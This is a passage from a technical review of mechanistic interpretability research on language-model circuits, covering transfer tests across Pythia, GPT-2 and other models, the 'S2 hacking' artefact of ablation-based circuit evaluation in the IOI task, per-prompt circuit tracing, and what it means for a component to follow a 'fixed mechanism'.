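The measure also ignores sign. Circuit searches such as ACDC, which Sandoval used, typically keep a connection if removing it changes the output probabilities enough in either direction. A connection that supports the right answer on one set of prompts and opposes it on another counts as shared, so a polarity flip can occur even when the overlap is complete.

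Components shared between two tasks can affect them differently. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) cites a 78% overlap in attention heads between GPT-2 medium's circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and for naming an object's colour. Yet the shared inhibition heads help with IOI and slightly hurt colour naming.

Different components can also do the same job. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) compares two circuits that track which objects are in which box, one for sentences that describe a box's contents and one for sentences that describe putting something into it. The two circuits share few of the heads that tie objects to boxes, but when the researchers patched heads from one circuit to the other, they found that these heads serve a similar function.

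### Circuits that look different but work alike

In a *transfer test*, researchers take a circuit they found on one kind of input and check whether it works on another. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used such tests on a simple copying task. The model reads five tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens and the first five again, and then has to write the target. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and so obtained 75 circuits.

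The circuits looked quite different, with similarities from 0.37 to 0.79, and circuits for rare words were larger in the four bigger models. But the circuits found by two searches on the same band differed nearly as much as those found on different bands, with average similarity only 0.013 to 0.032 higher within a band.

To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers started from the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one. They then calculated

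transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the circuit's own condition.

A value near 1 means that the supposedly specialised connections help equally on every condition. The results ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. In the largest model, adding these connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by about one point. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

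Another test copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is limited evidence that the bands share a mechanism, because the results come from the layer where copying worked best, which was in the last fifth of the network in all four models. By then the stream probably contains the finished answer, so copying it would work however the model had found that answer.

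A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect a real difference. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules. Depending on the opening token, the model had to either copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Six models passed a separate check that the two rules depended on different components. In those models, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer efficiency of −0.06. Similarity was 0.21 between rules and 0.79 between repeated searches for the same rule. The tests can therefore detect a large difference, though perhaps not a subtle one in an ordinary language model.

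When the researchers kept every outgoing connection from the components in the shared core, instead of only those the search had selected, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Comparing components alone can therefore miss differences in how a model connects them.

None of these tests compares right answers with errors. The tests of IOI circuits against GPT-2's mistakes come closer, and in those tests the circuits failed to transfer to the errors. They reproduced nearly all of the model's right choices but fewer than half of its wrong ones.

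### When one task needs more than one circuit

Transfer also fails more often when the inputs differ in structure, not just in how common their words are. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI sentences with two or three people, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models.

| Do the circuits transfer? | Pairs | Median similarity |
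|---|---|---|
| In both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| In one direction only | 86 | 0.55 |
| In neither direction | 7 | 0.45 |

Similarity is nearly the same in the first two rows, so it would have been a poor substitute for the transfer test. The many one-way failures are ambiguous, because a circuit for a simple variant may fail on a harder one either when the model does something different there or when it does the same thing plus additional steps. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first of several objects in boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

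Rai, Geva and Yao also searched for one circuit on a deliberate mixture of additions and box questions in Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the box questions. Circuits found on either task alone did not work on the other, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. Almost all of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so the search had merged two mechanisms into one faithful circuit. If a component helped in one mechanism and hurt in the other, the merged circuit would show only its average effect.

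### A circuit for every prompt

Tracing each prompt separately avoids this averaging. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do this by working out why each head attends where it does. They split a head's query and key matrices into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, each with a fixed strength σₖ. The attention score from position d to position s is then

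score = Σₖ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s),

where x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions. Each stream is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so the score splits further into what each component contributes along each direction. The method removes the most important contributions one at a time until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the *signals* that caused the attention, and the method then traces the attention of the heads that sent them. It needs only an ordinary run of the model, with no patching and no second prompt.

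The researchers applied the method to IOI sentences with 15 wordings and both orders of the names, and grouped the circuits by similarity. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clear families, one for each name order. Pythia-160M's circuits grouped by wording instead, and Gemma-2 2B's followed neither pattern cleanly. The families separated better when the comparison included signals as well as components.

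In GPT-2, the Name Mover 9.9 appears in typical circuits from both families but receives different signals. For example, in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", which draws 9.9's attention to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, this mark can't identify it, and 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. These descriptions come from labels that a language model generated automatically. Of the GPT-2 labels, 63% passed a test of whether they distinguished relevant text from random text.

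Franco and colleagues interpret the two families as different mechanisms for finding the right name. The signals that enter head 9.9's queries point in partly opposite directions in the two circuits, which fits that interpretation but also fits a simpler one, that both circuits follow the rule "avoid the marked position". GPT-2's position signal, which records where the repeated name first appeared, reverses when the names swap places, so one rule could produce opposite signals for the two orders. That rule would not so easily explain why the signals at the names themselves are almost unrelated.

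The tracing covered only prompts that the model answered correctly, so it is unknown whether errors form their own family or fall into the same families as right answers. Tracing errors too would test more directly whether wrong answers need a separate mechanism.

### A circuit that succeeds where its rule should fail

The published rule for IOI is to discard the repeated name and write the other. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested it on sentences that repeat both names. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary is happy, and the model has to name the person John then gives a drink to. Each name appears twice, so the rule gives no answer. Another variant mentions Mary three times, so a rule that discards the most repeated name would choose "John". The table gives the right name's average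 lead in logits.

| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

When both names are repeated, the original circuit still works and does better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits, in this case by replacing everything outside the circuit with averages. They called the effect *S2 hacking*, after the label S2 for the subject's second mention. Only the subject occurred twice in the original prompts, so the circuit includes a path into the Duplicate Token heads from the second "John" but none from a second "Mary". The replacement therefore deletes the information that "Mary" is repeated too, and the S-Inhibition heads can only suppress "John", which is always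 the wrong name.

The full model doesn't have this help. Its head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", whereas in the isolated circuit the same head attends more than twice as much to "John". The circuit's success is thus a by-product of the test and provides little evidence of how GPT-2 handles these sentences.

To explain the model itself, the researchers restored the missing paths. The new circuits use the same 26 heads, but add 10 connections when the prompt mentions Mary twice and 20 when it mentions her three times. Starting from the old circuit guaranteed some of this overlap. But when the researchers tested every head in the model by path patching, the same Name Movers and S-Inhibition heads stood out.

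The added paths work against the right answer. The heads that detect repetition cause later heads to suppress the repeated name, which helps at the second "John" but hurts at the second "Mary". Their total effect reverses between two positions in one sentence, and a single rule, "mark a repeated name", explains both effects. The model still usually prefers "Mary", partly because S-Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to "John". It also does better when the right name comes first. Head 2.2, which favours the first name, may be responsible, but the researchers left that mechanism for later work.

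### Three meanings of "fixed mechanism"

The disagreement over whether a model uses a fixed mechanism is partly about words. The phrase can mean any of the following:

- **Same parts:** the same components and connections matter on both kinds of input.
- **Same rule:** one short description, such as "copies the name it attends to", predicts what a component writes on both.
- **Same effect:** the component supports the right answer on both, or opposes it on both.

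These can come apart in almost any combination.

| Comparison | Same parts | Same rule | Same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's Name Movers on right and wrong names | yes | yes, for what they copy | no |
| Heads that detect repetition, at "John" and at "Mary" | yes | yes | no |
| Pythia's copying circuits for rare and common words | partly | apparently | yes |
| Head 9.9 with the names in either order | yes | yes for copying, unclear for attention | yes |
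| Small transformers trained on two rules | mostly not | no | yes |
| Gemma's heads 9.3 and 13.5, which switch sides in knowledge conflicts | yes | unknown | no |

A polarity flip means that one component has opposite effects on two inputs. This contradicts "same effect" but not "same parts" for that component. We can't determine from the sign of the contribution whether the rule also changes.

Many components are named for their effects. The "S" in "S-Inhibition head" stands for the subject, which is the wrong name in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The label is inaccurate when the sentence repeats the right name. Nainani and colleagues call these heads "Inhibition heads" in the new circuits because they can suppress either name.

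### For and against keeping the description

Describing a component by a fixed rule is useful mainly because the rule can predict when the component will switch from helping to hurting. If the heads in GPT-2 mark any repeated name, repeating the right name should reduce its lead. The lead did fall, from 3.48 to 2.12 and then to 1.23. Someone who knew only that these heads help the model avoid the wrong name would have had no reason to expect this. The copying rule for Name Movers also held when altered queries made them write a wrong name. The stamps and amplifiers that Agarwal and colleagues identified also have rules that predict when they will hurt. Without such rules, researchers would need a new description for each kind of error and could not predict the next one.

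However, the copying rule leaves out how a head selects what to copy, and the evidence for a single rule is weakest there. Head 9.9 receives different signals for the two name orders. The model's current prediction only partly explains where GPT-2's copy-suppression head attends. Nobody has proposed and tested any rule for Gemma's two heads.

The evidence that a whole circuit follows one rule is even weaker. Researchers usually find circuits by averaging over prompts that the model mostly gets right, but the mixed circuit for additions and box questions shows that these averages can hide two mechanisms. They then test the circuit with the rest of the model ablated, but S2 hacking shows that the ablated model can produce right answers in a way the intact model does not.

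There is therefore good evidence that some components follow a fixed rule in what they write, but much weaker evidence that the circuits containing them do. A stricter test would be to work out the whole rule, including what directs the attention, using only prompts that the model answers correctly, and then predict the sign of each contribution on prompts it gets wrong. For the Name Movers, the rule would have to account for the influence of the object in the sentence, which is still unexplained.
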